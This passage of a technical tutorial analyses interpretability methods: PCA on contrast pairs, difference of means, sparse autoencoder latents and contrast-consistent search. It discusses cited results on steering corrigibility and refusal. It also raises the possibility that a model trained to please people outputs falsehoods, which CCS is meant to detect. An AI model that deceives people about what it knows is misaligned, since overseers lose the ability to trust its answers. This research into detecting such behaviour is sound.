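(1/n) Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ = mmᵀ + C

where C is the covariance of the eᵢ, the scatter of the pairs around their mean. With random signs, PCA returns the top eigenvector of this matrix. Subtracting the mean from unsigned differences leaves only C, which removes the signal that the researcher wanted.

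*Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) describes the same effect for PCA in general. If the mean lies along the first component of the uncentred data, centring removes that component and the second becomes the first.

The recipes described earlier differ on this point.

| Recipe | Matrix behind the first component |
|---|---|
| *Representation Engineering*, alternating signs | mmᵀ + C |
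| Beaglehole and colleagues, random signs | mmᵀ + C |
| *EasySteer*, each pair centred on its midpoint | mmᵀ + C, up to scale |
| *EasySteer*, raw differences | mmᵀ + C, or C if the software subtracts the mean |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, mean subtracted | C |
| von Rütte and colleagues, random pairs | 2Σ_w + ½δδᵀ |

*Representation Engineering* also used random pairs to read concepts from activations. It reports that they often work well enough, but that pairs chosen to differ in the concept give more consistent results. The formulas suggest why. The concept enters with weight 1 for contrast pairs, instead of ½ for random pairs, even if the two members of a contrast pair have nothing else in common and C is 2Σ_w. If they share a topic, C is smaller.

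The next table gives the cosine between the first component and the difference of means in the toy model. In the matched row, 15 of the 16 units of vertical variance come from a topic that both members of a pair share, so those 15 units cancel.

| Input to PCA | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled activations | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Unmatched pairs, random signs | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Matched pairs, random signs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
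| Unmatched pairs, mean subtracted | 0.97 | 0.24 |

After the mean is subtracted, PCA returns the same vertical direction for both concepts, and concept A again scores well by accident. If the pairs are also matched, C is the same in every direction, so the first component is arbitrary.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue against PCA using the ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector m. The differences then have no variance, so the first component is undefined. This is true only after subtracting the mean. If the differences are given random signs, the matrix that PCA decomposes is mmᵀ, and its first component is exactly the direction of m.

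PCA can still find the concept after subtracting the mean if the contrast is stronger in some pairs than in others. If Δᵢ = aᵢm + eᵢ and aᵢ varies between pairs, then C contains mmᵀ multiplied by the variance of the aᵢ. Subtracting the mean also removes any confound that is identical in every pair, which the difference of means would keep.

### PCA against difference of means

Im and Li compared steering vectors at layer 13 of Llama-7B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The table gives the average probability (in percent) of the answer that shows the behaviour, first when they added the vector and then when they subtracted it. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction by humans.

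| Method | Corrigibility | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 85.7 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 23.3 |
| Logistic classifier | 79.5 / 37.1 | 79.2 / 48.7 |
| PCA on pair differences | 64.3 / 51.5 | 64.5 / 63.0 |
| PCA on pooled activations | 63.9 / 63.1 | 64.9 / 63.7 |

Adding or subtracting the pooled component made almost no difference, so it had little to do with either behaviour. In Im and Li's plots for corrigibility, the positive and negative activations differ along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vectors.

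The answer letters are a plausible cause. Both halves of a pair contain the same question but end in different letters. If the desired answer is A in some questions and B in others, the difference between the letters flips sign from pair to pair, so it cancels in the mean difference but contributes in full to C. PCA would find the letter difference even with random signs, if the letter changes the activations more than the behaviour does.

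Ribeiro and colleagues, who looked for a code correctness direction, also found difference of means better on both of their benchmarks, but the gap was smaller. On pairs that differ by a single bug, difference of means reached 83.3% accuracy and PCA reached 81.4% with tasks from BigCodeBench. With tasks from HumanEval, difference of means reached 71.6% and PCA reached 65.1%. They say that PCA loses the concept if something else dominates, while difference of means mixes the concept with every other systematic difference between the classes. Their PCA subtracts the mean, so its good results suggest that the strength of the correctness signal varies between pairs.

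The most recent comparison favours PCA. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards mentioning a given thing, adopting a style, refusing, or talking nonsense. A language model judged whether each output showed the behaviour and was still readable, and the scores are the best over a range of layers and steering strengths. In the ordinary contrast, they subtracted activations for negative prompts. In their "tail subtraction", the negative prompt is the end of the positive one, so it keeps the final question and the opening words of the answer but omits the instruction and examples that call for the behaviour.

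| Model | Contrast | Difference of means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | ordinary | 0.601 | 0.769 |
| Gemma-2-9B | tail subtraction | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary | 0.348 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | tail subtraction | 0.546 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 0.584 | 0.650 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | tail subtraction | 0.725 | 0.770 |

PCA leads by 0.07 to 0.17 with the ordinary contrast and by at most 0.05 with tail subtraction. If the PCA keeps the mean difference, we should expect this pattern, because better matching shrinks C and brings the first component closer to m. Ye and colleagues call their differences "centered", which could mean that they centred each pair on its midpoint or that they subtracted the mean over all pairs. If they subtracted the mean over all pairs, PCA must have relied on differences in strength between pairs.

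The conflict with Im and Li probably has several causes. Ye and colleagues used open-ended prompts with no answer letters, and they searched for the best layers for each method instead of using one fixed layer.

PCA directions may also transfer well even when they classify less accurately than a probe on the kind of data they were trained on. Beaglehole and colleagues trained detectors for hallucinated answers on Llama-3.1-8B activations. On the same kind of question, PCA with random signs reached 77.3% accuracy and a logistic probe 92.8%. When they applied both directions to a more general hallucination test, PCA reached 80.1% and the probe 71.0%. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.24 on that test. A badly placed threshold could explain that score, so the result isn't firm evidence that the probe's direction was worse.

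### k-means

Clustering the activations into two groups with k-means has much in common with PCA. Total variance is fixed, so keeping the points close to their group's centre is the same as maximising the variance between the groups,

p(1 − p)‖c₁ − c₂‖²

where c₁ and c₂ are the centres and p is the share of points in the first group. For concept B in the toy model, splitting the texts by class gives 17/4 = 4.25. Splitting them into an upper and a lower half gives about 10, so k-means does that instead. The line between its centres has a cosine of 0.33 with the difference of means, the same as PCA.

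Unlike PCA, k-means favors directions along which the data form two clumps. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud in half captures only 2/π, or 64%, of its variance along the direction of the cut, whereas separating two tight clumps captures nearly all of it. k-means can therefore find a concept that forms two clumps even when the first principal component follows a nuisance feature. If concept B's shift were doubled, k-means would split the texts almost perfectly by class, and its direction would have a cosine of nearly 1 with the difference of means, compared with 0.86 for PCA. This advantage disappears if the nuisance feature also forms two clumps, as an answer letter does.

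### Checking what a component represents

The share of variance a component explains is weak evidence of what it represents. In the toy model, the first component explains 94% of the variance for concept A and 77% for concept B, and neither figure reflects the concept. The gap between the first and second components' shares is more useful, because if the shares are similar, a new sample of texts could swap the components' order.

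With a few labels, a researcher can measure how much of the variance along the component lies between the classes. This is 20% for A and 3% for B. The same calculation works for any nuisance feature that divides the texts into groups, such as topic, final token or answer letter. For sentence length, the researcher can use a squared correlation instead. If a nuisance feature accounts for 60% of the variance along the component and the concept for 5%, the component represents the nuisance feature, regardless of its cosine with a labelled direction.

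Plots can reveal nuisances that nobody thought to measure. The usual plot shows the texts along the first two components, coloured by label and then by each candidate nuisance. If clusters appear that match none of the colourings, reading a few texts from each cluster may reveal what they have in common. Im and Li instead plot the extracted direction on the horizontal axis and the strongest remaining component on the vertical axis, which shows whether the classes separate along the direction or perpendicular to it.

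The second to fifth components are worth checking in the same way, because when one strong nuisance variable dominates the first component, the concept is often the second. For concept B, the second component has a cosine of 0.95 with the difference of means and an AUROC of 0.995. But choosing the best of five components requires labels and raises the chance level, so the researcher should choose on one half of the texts and report the cosine and AUROC on the other.

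In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied repetition and sycophancy by using a logistic classifier to choose a small set of neurons, then looking for the main directions of variation within that set. Choosing the neurons first removes much of the irrelevant high-variance activity. A high-variance direction still need not distinguish the behaviour, so they compare the result with two supervised directions, a logistic direction and Σ_w⁻¹δ. Because selecting the neurons takes labels, agreement between these directions isn't evidence that an unsupervised method found the concept by itself.

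## Matching a sparse autoencoder latent to a labelled direction

PCA ranks directions by variance, so a concept can fall outside the first few components if activations vary little along its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has thousands of directions, so the concept is much more likely to appear among them. The remaining task is to find the latent for the concept and judge whether its direction matches the difference of means or the probe.

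### How an SAE learns its dictionary

Training adjusts an SAE's encoder, which turns an activation x into latent activations f, and its decoder, which turns f into the rebuilt activation x̂, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + β Σⱼ fⱼ

over activations from a large body of text. The first part is the rebuilding error. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents, so the SAE does best when it rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Researchers usually fix the decoder vectors at length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the vectors. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, kept the 256 most active of 2,048 latents for each activation of a model that predicts protein structures.

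Without a sparsity constraint, a dictionary whose vectors were mixtures of the original ones could reconstruct the activations just as well, so no single vector would have a particular meaning. Sparsity favours vectors for things that occur in some texts and not in others, whether or not those things match the researcher's concepts. If two latents that each cover half of a concept give a lower training loss than one latent for the whole concept, training tends to produce two.

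We can also build a dictionary for the toy model, with one latent for each axis and activations f₁ = x₁ + 5 and f₂ = x₂ + 20. The decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the decoder bias subtracts the 5 and the 20. These offsets are five standard deviations on each axis, so both latents stay above zero for practically every text. This means the dictionary isn't sparse, but it reconstructs every activation perfectly and is easy to work through by hand.

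### Three ways to choose a latent

The quickest way is to search Neuronpedia, a public website that lists the latents of many published SAEs with short descriptions written by a language model. These descriptions can be unreliable. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, looked for latents that become active when a prompt asks Gemma-2-9B-it to answer in lowercase. The descriptions of the two candidates mention audio production and the punctuation of conversations. Yet adding each one separately to the activations, with no instruction in the prompt, made the model answer in lowercase 91% and 92% of the time. Two latents whose descriptions do mention JSON, added in the same way, produced JSON answers only 44% and 26% of the time.

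A second way is to score labelled texts by each latent's activation and keep the latent that separates the classes best. This method depends on complete labels. Jedryszek and colleagues tested a probe for helices, a common shape in proteins, against two sets of labels for the same activations. Its F1 score was 0.85 with labels for every position in the protein and 0.41 with a curated database that covers only the regions people have studied. About 90% of the apparent false positives under the database labels were real helices. With incomplete labels, a latent that detects the concept everywhere can therefore score lower than one that happens to be active in the annotated regions.

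Jedryszek and colleagues also warn that picking the best of many latents inflates the scores of rare concepts. In their SAE, one in eight latents is active at a time. If all latents were active equally often and unrelated to the concept, each would have a 1/8³ (1/512) chance of being active on all three of a concept's positive examples, so about four of 2,048 latents would do so by luck.

The third way is to take the latent whose vector has the highest cosine with the labelled direction. Reporting that cosine as evidence of agreement is circular, because the latent was chosen to maximise it. The best match among many random vectors would also have a cosine well above the chance level for a single pair, and noise in the labelled direction happens to raise its cosine with some latents.

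Choosing the latent on half of the texts and reporting its cosine with a direction from the other half removes the effect of chance matches in one sample, but not the effect of the shape of the activations. In the toy model, when two groups of texts don't differ in any concept, the better-matching latent still has a cosine of at least 0.9, ignoring sign, with their difference of means 77% of the time. This happens because the difference mostly points up or down, as the vertical latent does, and it will do so again on new texts. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best latent, detects this effect.

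Choosing the latent that best separates the positive texts from the negative ones is safer, but the two results still aren't independent if the labelled direction comes from the same texts. A latent that is more active on the positive texts contributes to the difference of means between the two sets, as the identity below shows.

The criteria can also disagree. For concept A in the toy model, both latents separate the classes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76. The vertical latent has a cosine of 0.97 with the difference of means, (1, 4), and 0.24 with the best probe, (4, 1). For the horizontal latent, the two figures are reversed. The latent closest to concept A therefore depends on which labelled direction is used. For concept B, all the criteria pick the horizontal latent.

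### Decoder with difference of means, encoder with probe

A latent's decoder vector is best compared with the difference of means, since both describe a change in the activations, and its encoder vector with the probe, since both read from the activations. The encoder and decoder vectors point in different directions when features overlap. Suppose a model has two features, with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an activation is the sum of the two in amounts f₁ and f₂. Its inner product with (1, 0) is f₁ + 0.6f₂, which includes a contribution from the second feature. An encoder vector of (1, −0.75) removes that contribution and returns exactly f₁, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The probe tilts away from interfering features for the same reason. The difference of means for the first feature is a multiple of (1, 0), so its cosine with this encoder vector would be only 0.8 even though the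 SAE had captured the feature perfectly.

An encoder vector is only part of a detector, because the latent also has a bias and outputs zero below its threshold. Correlating the latent's activation with the probe's score over the same texts tests more directly than comparing their directions whether the two detect the same thing.

This matters because the direction of a latent and the texts on which it is active can be unrelated. Suvorikova and colleagues measure how far two latents are active together with

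E[fⱼfₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²])

which is 0 if they never overlap and 1 if their activations are always proportional. They prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active on the same text, or have perpendicular decoder vectors and always be active together, even in SAEs that rebuild every activation exactly. Removing either latent changes the model's output. To a first approximation, if the later layers respond in the same way to every text, the similarity of the two changes is the co-activation multiplied by the output-weighted cosine of the decoder vectors. Two latents that are never active together therefore have unrelated effects, even if their decoder vectors are identical.

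### A difference of means as a sum of latents

An SAE gives an exact breakdown of any difference of means. Write each activation as its reconstruction plus the error that remains:

x = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + b_dec + error(x)

Average this over the positive texts, average it over the negative texts, and subtract. The bias b_dec is the same in both averages, so it cancels:

δ = Σⱼ Δfⱼ dⱼ + Δerror

Here Δfⱼ is the change in latent j's mean activation between the classes, and Δerror is the change in the mean error. Zaigrajew and colleagues compute the sum by decoding the difference between the mean latents. In the toy model, the identity for concept A is (1, 4) = 1 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with no error.

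The inner product of δ with the decoder vector of latent k, which has length 1, gives their cosine:

cos(δ, dₖ) = (Δfₖ + Σ_{j≠k} Δfⱼ dⱼ·dₖ + Δerror·dₖ) / ‖δ‖

If the decoder vectors are perpendicular and the error is the same in both classes, the cosine between latent k's decoder vector and the difference of means δ is Δfₖ/‖δ‖, and the squared cosines of all the latents sum to 1. If m latents share the concept equally, each has a cosine of 1/√m with δ. Real decoder vectors are often not quite perpendicular, especially when they represent related concepts. If every pair of the m vectors has a cosine of c, each latent's cosine with δ becomes √((1 + (m − 1)c)/m).

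| Latents sharing the concept | Cosine of each with δ, perpendicular | Cosine of each with δ, pairwise cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The second column shows that a latent with a modest cosine can be a full member of the set of latents that make up the concept. The third shows that a latent can have a cosine of 0.6 even if dozens of latents share the concept, because they overlap with one another.

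The changes Δfⱼ can be negative. Suppose one latent is active on praise, another is about equally active on complaints, and their directions are perpendicular. The difference of means for sentiment is then proportional to d_praise − d_complaint. Its cosine is only about 0.71 with the praise latent and −0.71 with the complaint latent, although the two latents together represent sentiment completely. A similar pair of latents could represent truth and falsehood.

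The number of latents needed to approach δ is more informative than the single best cosine. To find it, the researcher adds the terms Δfⱼdⱼ one at a time, largest first, and computes the cosine of each partial sum with a difference of means from new texts. If δ is the sum of m perpendicular terms of equal size, k of them reach a cosine of √(k/m), so a concept that nine latents share equally needs eight of them to pass 0.9.

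### Measured cosines with differences of means

Xie reports fourteen cosines, each between a single latent and a difference of means. For each task, Xie ran two versions of every prompt through a Gemma-2 model, one with an instruction such as "Wrap the entire output in JSON format" and one without. For arithmetic word problems, the first version had eight worked examples instead of an instruction. The labelled vector is the average difference in activations between the two versions. To choose a latent, Xie listed the most active latents at the last token for each version and removed those on both lists.

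For Gemma-2-9B-it at layer 31, the cosine between the latent and the difference of means was 0.45 to 0.50 for three formatting instructions, 0.30 (Hindi) to 0.52 (Italian) for eight languages, and 0.10 for a limit on the number of sentences. The median of these twelve is 0.45. For the worked examples, the cosine was 0.22 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Gemma-2-9B. All fourteen cosines are far above the chance level for activations of 2,304 or 3,584 dimensions. However, a cosine of 0.45 means that the latent accounts for only about 20% of the squared length of the difference of means.

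Some of the rest probably has nothing to do with the task. Latent 5679 became one of the five most active latents for all ten languages that Xie examined as soon as the prompt named a language. Xie treats it as irrelevant to the particular language and doesn't steer with it. But the difference of means for German includes everything that an instruction changes, so it contains the shift along this latent as well as the shift along the latent for German. Subtracting the average of the ten language vectors from each of them would remove most of this shared part, which should raise the cosines with the language-specific latents.

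The difference-of-means directions for uppercase and lowercase have a cosine above 0.5 with each other, as high as the cosine of either one with the latent for the same concept. These results fail Campbell and Fiske's test of discriminant validity, which requires directions for one concept from different methods to be more similar than directions for different concepts from one method. Most pairs of latents have cosines close to zero, although the latents for Thai and Vietnamese have a cosine of 0.47.

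The cosines are also weak evidence of whether the latent can replace the difference of means. The next table gives the share of answers that followed the format when Xie added each vector to the activations, with no instruction in the prompt.

| Format | Cosine of latent with difference of means | Best single latent | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.45 | 43.9% | 97.6% |
| Uppercase | 0.49 | 81.6% | 65.5% |
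| Lowercase | 0.50 | 92.2% | 95.6% |

The three cosines are nearly equal, but the latent does much worse than the difference of means for JSON, slightly worse for lowercase and better for uppercase. Xie tested several latents for JSON and lowercase but gives only one cosine per format, and each figure comes from a single run.

For arithmetic, the two vectors seem to have made the model start its answers with different words. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the latent had almost the same effect on Gemma-2-2B as writing "Since" at the start of the answer (18.9% correct against 18.4%). The difference of means made the model begin with "If", after which it got 13.0% correct. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.22 and produce different opening words, so they may represent different things, though both came from the same worked examples.

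### Measured cosines with probe directions

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared latents with linear probes at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, using dictionaries of about 65,000 and 131,000 latents. They ranked the latents for sentiment, toxicity and a task about conflicting information by four scores, including the change in mean activation, Δfⱼ, and the change in how often a latent is active. They then trained the probes on the same activations and computed the cosine similarity between each ranked latent and the probe direction.

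In most cases, the cosine between a latent and the probe fell roughly exponentially with the latent's rank. The latents closest to the probe were near the top of the list, and most of the others had little similarity to it. But a few latents far down the list were also close to the probe. Liu and colleagues attribute these to splitting, in which an SAE represents one concept with several latents.

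Part of the downward trend follows from algebra. By the identity, a latent's cosine with the difference of means δ is Δfₖ divided by a constant, plus the overlap with other latents, so ranking latents by Δfₖ is close to ranking them by that cosine. A probe is trained on the same texts used to compute δ and usually overlaps with it. The exceptions are more informative than the trend, because a latent with a small Δfₖ can have a high cosine with the probe only if it overlaps with other latents or the error, or if the probe differs from δ.

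Liu and colleagues conclude that latents close to the probe direction also steer the model more effectively. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't steer with latents one at a time. Increasing the number of latents in the steering vector from 100 to 1,500 didn't steadily improve it. When they kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, some of the 32 random sets did better than the top 100. Both results show that a latent's rank is an imperfect guide to its effect, but they don't test whether cosine similarity to the probe direction is a better one.

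They also tested a selection method that adds the nearest neighbours of the top-ranked latents, measured by decoder cosine. It raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking score in their main comparison, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. Their examples suggest that a neighbour isn't always a fragment of the same concept. A latent described as expressing strong frustration or anger had a cosine of 0.20 with one for profanity, which seems related. But a latent about values in relationships had a higher cosine, 0.44, with one for programming errors. Either unrelated latents can have quite similar decoder vectors, or the descriptions are wrong.

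The result also depends on how the latents are weighted. Liu and colleagues weight each latent by its mean activation in the class where it is more active. In the identity, the weight is the difference between the latent's mean activations in the two classes. A latent with a mean activation of 10 on positive texts and 9 on negative ones gets a weight of 10 under the first rule and 1 under the second, so a vector built by the first rule can be far from the difference of means even if it includes every latent.

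### When the dictionary holds the concept but no single latent does

Jedryszek and colleagues compared single latents with probes on the protein model, where the labels are unusually good. Software labelled each position in a protein chain as part of a helix, a strand or a coil, the three basic shapes. The SAEs were trained on 84,074 unlabelled proteins. On held-out proteins, a logistic probe on the raw activations had an F1 of 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, while the best single latent had 0.73 and 0.51. Across the three shapes, the probe's F1 was 0.12 to 0.32 higher.

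A logistic probe on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1, so the SAE had kept nearly all of the information but spread it over many latents. In a later part of the model, which generates the coordinates of the atoms, the probe recovered about 82%.

The 97% doesn't show that the latents are good units for these concepts, however. For any probe u, the score of a rebuilt activation is

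u·x̂ = Σⱼ (u·dⱼ) fⱼ + constant

An SAE's rebuilt activations are a linear function of its latents, so a probe on the latents can copy any probe on the rebuilt activations by giving latent j the weight u·dⱼ, where u is the copied probe's direction and dⱼ is the latent's decoder direction. If the SAE rebuilds activations well, a probe on all its latents will do well even if no single latent resembles the concept. The gap in performance between a probe on a single latent and a probe on the full set measures how well the dictionary lines up with the labels, with a smaller gap meaning a closer match.

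The single latents were also less reliable for intervening on the model. Adding the probe direction for coils increased the share of coils in the predicted structure, but adding the best coil latent did not.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting can take two forms. In the first, the m latents that share a concept point in different directions, and each has a cosine of about 1/√m with the difference of means. In the second, the latents have the same decoder vector but are active on different texts, so splitting does not lower their cosines. Suvorikova and colleagues use this second form as an idealised model, in which a single latent in one SAE corresponds to several in another, each active on its own part of the data.

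Suppose four such latents each activate on a quarter of the positive texts and on none of the negative ones. Every decoder vector then has a cosine of 1 with the difference of means. But each latent scores a positive text above a negative one only a quarter of the time and ties otherwise, so its AUROC is 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625. A researcher would therefore report a perfect match if they chose by cosine but a poor detector if they chose by AUROC.

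Absorption is a different failure, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. A latent for a general concept is inactive on texts where a latent for a more specific concept is active, because the specific latent represents both concepts there. Suppose the general feature "city" has direction g, the specific feature "Paris" has direction p, and g and p are perpendicular unit vectors. An activation for Paris contains g + p. One dictionary can reconstruct this sum using two latents, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2β. Another can use a single latent with the decoder vector (g + p)/√2 and an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41β. The second penalty is lower, so the sparsity term pushes the SAE to learn a "Paris" latent that also represents "city" and to keep the city latent inactive on Paris.

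If a quarter of the city texts in a dataset are about Paris, the difference of means for "city" is g + 0.25p. The table compares this direction with the two latents of the absorbing dictionary, assuming that neither latent is active on texts without cities.

| Latent | Cosine with difference of means | AUROC for "city" |
|---|---|---|
| City | 0.97 | 0.875 |
| Paris | 0.86 | 0.625 |

The city latent's decoder vector has a high cosine with "city", although the latent is inactive on every text about Paris. The Paris latent's decoder vector also has a high cosine with "city", although that latent is active on only one city. Absorption does show up in the encoder. To be inactive on Paris but active on other cities, the city latent needs an encoder vector such as g − p, which has an inner product of zero with g + p and a cosine of 0.71 with g. A low cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder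 vectors is therefore a reason to look for texts that contain the concept but don't activate the latent, though overlap between features also lowers this cosine.

### Other seeds and other sizes

A latent depends on the particular SAE dictionary it comes from as well as on the model. Suvorikova and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained identically apart from the random seed learn different features. They also cite Leask and colleagues, who matched the latents of small and large dictionaries by decoder cosine and found no canonical set of latents.

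Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much SAEs disagree by training groups of them on the same data from different seeds. For each pair of SAEs, they matched latents to minimize the total mismatch in when the latents are active, weighting each latent by its energy (the mean of its squared activation). A latent's weight can be split among several partners. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, one latent in each of two SAEs responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the first latent's weight was matched to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight, so the two overlap but are not the same unit.

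In larger dictionaries, with 3,072 and 6,144 latents, the mismatch between seeds came disproportionately from weak latents. The strongest latents held half of the energy but accounted for 16% to 29% of the mismatch, while the weakest held a tenth of the energy and accounted for 28% to 40%. A latent for a rare concept is therefore more likely to depend on the seed than one for a common feature of text.

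Larger dictionaries also tend to split concepts more finely. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained small SAEs on the differences between activations for unsafe and safe answers. The number of latents with a distinct meaning that passed their filter was 7 of 16 in the smallest dictionary, then 8 of 32, 18 of 64 and 33 of 128 in the larger ones. One latent in the smallest dictionary covered break-ins to computer systems, while the 64-latent dictionary had separate latents for malware, hacking techniques, software vulnerabilities and denial-of-service attacks.

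If the labelled direction is a broad concept, its best cosine with a single latent should fall as the dictionary grows, because the concept splits across more latents and m rises in 1/√m. If the concept is narrow, the cosine may rise instead once the dictionary is large enough to give it its own latent. A paper that reports this cosine should therefore state the dictionary's size and, where several SAEs exist for the same layer, repeat the comparison with another seed. The difference of means is the same for every SAE, so any change in the cosine comes from the SAE.

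### Rebuilding a labelled vector from latents

Researchers sometimes try to interpret a difference of means by passing it through the encoder and seeing which latents activate. The result can be misleading because the encoder's biases and thresholds are fitted to activations, whereas a difference of means is the change between two mean activations and is usually much shorter than either.

In the toy dictionary, the difference of means for concept B is (4, 1). Encoding this vector gives f₁ = 4 + 5 = 9 and f₂ = 1 + 20 = 21, so the vertical latent looks more than twice as important as the horizontal one. The true changes in mean activation are Δf₁ = 4 and Δf₂ = 1, because the offsets of 5 and 20 appear in both classes and cancel. Decoding 9 and 21 still returns exactly (4, 1), so a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the encoded values match the changes in mean activation.

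Thresholds cause the opposite error. Suppose a latent activates only when its encoder score exceeds 5, and the scores are 7 on positive texts and 6 on negative ones. Its activations are 2 and 1, so Δf is 1. Encoding the difference of means gives a score of 7 − 6 = 1, which is below the threshold, so the latent doesn't appear.

The encoder also can't represent a decrease. A latent that is more active on the negative texts has a negative Δf, but latent activations are never below zero. For the sentiment direction d_praise − d_complaint, the encoder can at best recover d_praise, whose cosine with the original direction is 0.71. Computing Δfⱼ from the texts avoids all three errors and, by the identity, leaves only Δerror unexplained.

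Hiramatsu and colleagues instead trained an SAE on differences between activations. They matched each positive activation with the most similar negative one and subtracted the two. The SAE had 16 latents and no decoder bias. They then rescaled the difference of means to the typical length of the training vectors and reconstructed it with the SAE. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the rescaled vector averaged 0.96 and was at least 0.94 in every case. The tests covered medical and unsafe text in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two layers each.

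This shows that an SAE can reconstruct a difference of means if it was trained on vectors of that kind. It is weaker evidence that the latents are the true parts of the vector. The difference of means is roughly the average of the SAE's training vectors, so we should expect a good reconstruction. The reconstruction also used 9 to 14 of the 16 latents, compared with an average of 4 for a training vector, so the difference of means isn't sparse in this dictionary. With that many latents, a different set of vectors could add up to the same total.

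Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't unique. A second seed gave broadly similar themes but different numbers of usable latents, for example six instead of four for medical text at one layer of Qwen. They also replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition (SVD), which here amounts to PCA without subtracting the mean. The SVD parts affected the model's answers about as consistently as the SAE's, but often had different meanings. For unsafe text at the later layer of Llama, the SAE's parts concerned disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while the only usable SVD part was the word "online".

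To measure consistency, they steered the model with each part on 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent change in each answer, and compared the names. In seven of the eight settings, the SAE's parts scored higher on average (0.29 to 0.55) than the difference of means (0.14 to 0.24), as expected if the difference of means mixes several concepts. But randomly drawn differences between one positive and one negative activation also beat the difference of means in five of the seven settings where any passed the same filter. Some of the apparent purity therefore comes from the filter, which favours vectors with consistent effects.

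## How contrast-consistent search chooses a direction

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a direction for truth by using the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, whereas with a sparse autoencoder someone has to pick out the latent for truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to find what a model represents as true without using human labels or the model's own answers. People may be unable to judge the answers to hard questions, and a model trained to imitate people or to produce answers they like may output falsehoods.

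In one test, "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" puts a list of absurd question-and-answer pairs before each question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that CCS stays accurate when a model imitates falsehoods. A list of correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the absurd list may have confused UnifiedQA without making it imitate falsehoods.

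### From questions to a probe

CCS starts from yes/no questions. Burns and colleagues turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and take the activation at each text's last token. One of the texts is true, but neither is labeled true or false.

The two activations differ in truth, but also because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the second difference, Burns and colleagues normalise the two sides separately. They subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and the mean of all the "No" activations from each "No" activation. A simple model shows what this does. Suppose that the two activations for question i are

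cᵢ + m + ½tᵢδ and cᵢ − m − ½tᵢδ

where cᵢ is whatever the two texts share, m is the effect of the word "Yes" or "No", δ is the difference between true and false texts, and tᵢ is +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Before normalisation, the difference within the pair is 2m + tᵢδ. Afterwards it is

(tᵢ − t̄)δ

where t̄ is the average of the tᵢ. The word effect m has gone. Subtracting the mean of the pair differences would remove the concept if the true text always came first, as the PCA recipes showed. Here the pairs run from "Yes" to "No", so the mean difference is mostly the effect of the words.

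This works best if half of the right answers are yes, which makes t̄ zero. If 90% are yes, t̄ is 0.8 and the variance along δ falls to 36% of its value in the balanced case. If all of them are yes, the truth signal disappears. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a forum post, reports that unbalanced training questions can make CCS and similar methods fail.

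The probe has the same form as a logistic probe and turns a normalised activation x into a probability that the text is true. Its weight vector θ is the CCS direction. For a new question, the "Yes" score is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this score exceeds 0.5 exactly when

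θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) > 0

The intercept cancels, so only the difference within the pair matters. The probe can therefore answer questions correctly even if no boundary separates the true texts from the false ones.

### The two losses, worked for one pair

Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over the pairs:

- consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Consistency is zero when the two probabilities add to one. Confidence is low when at least one of them is near zero.

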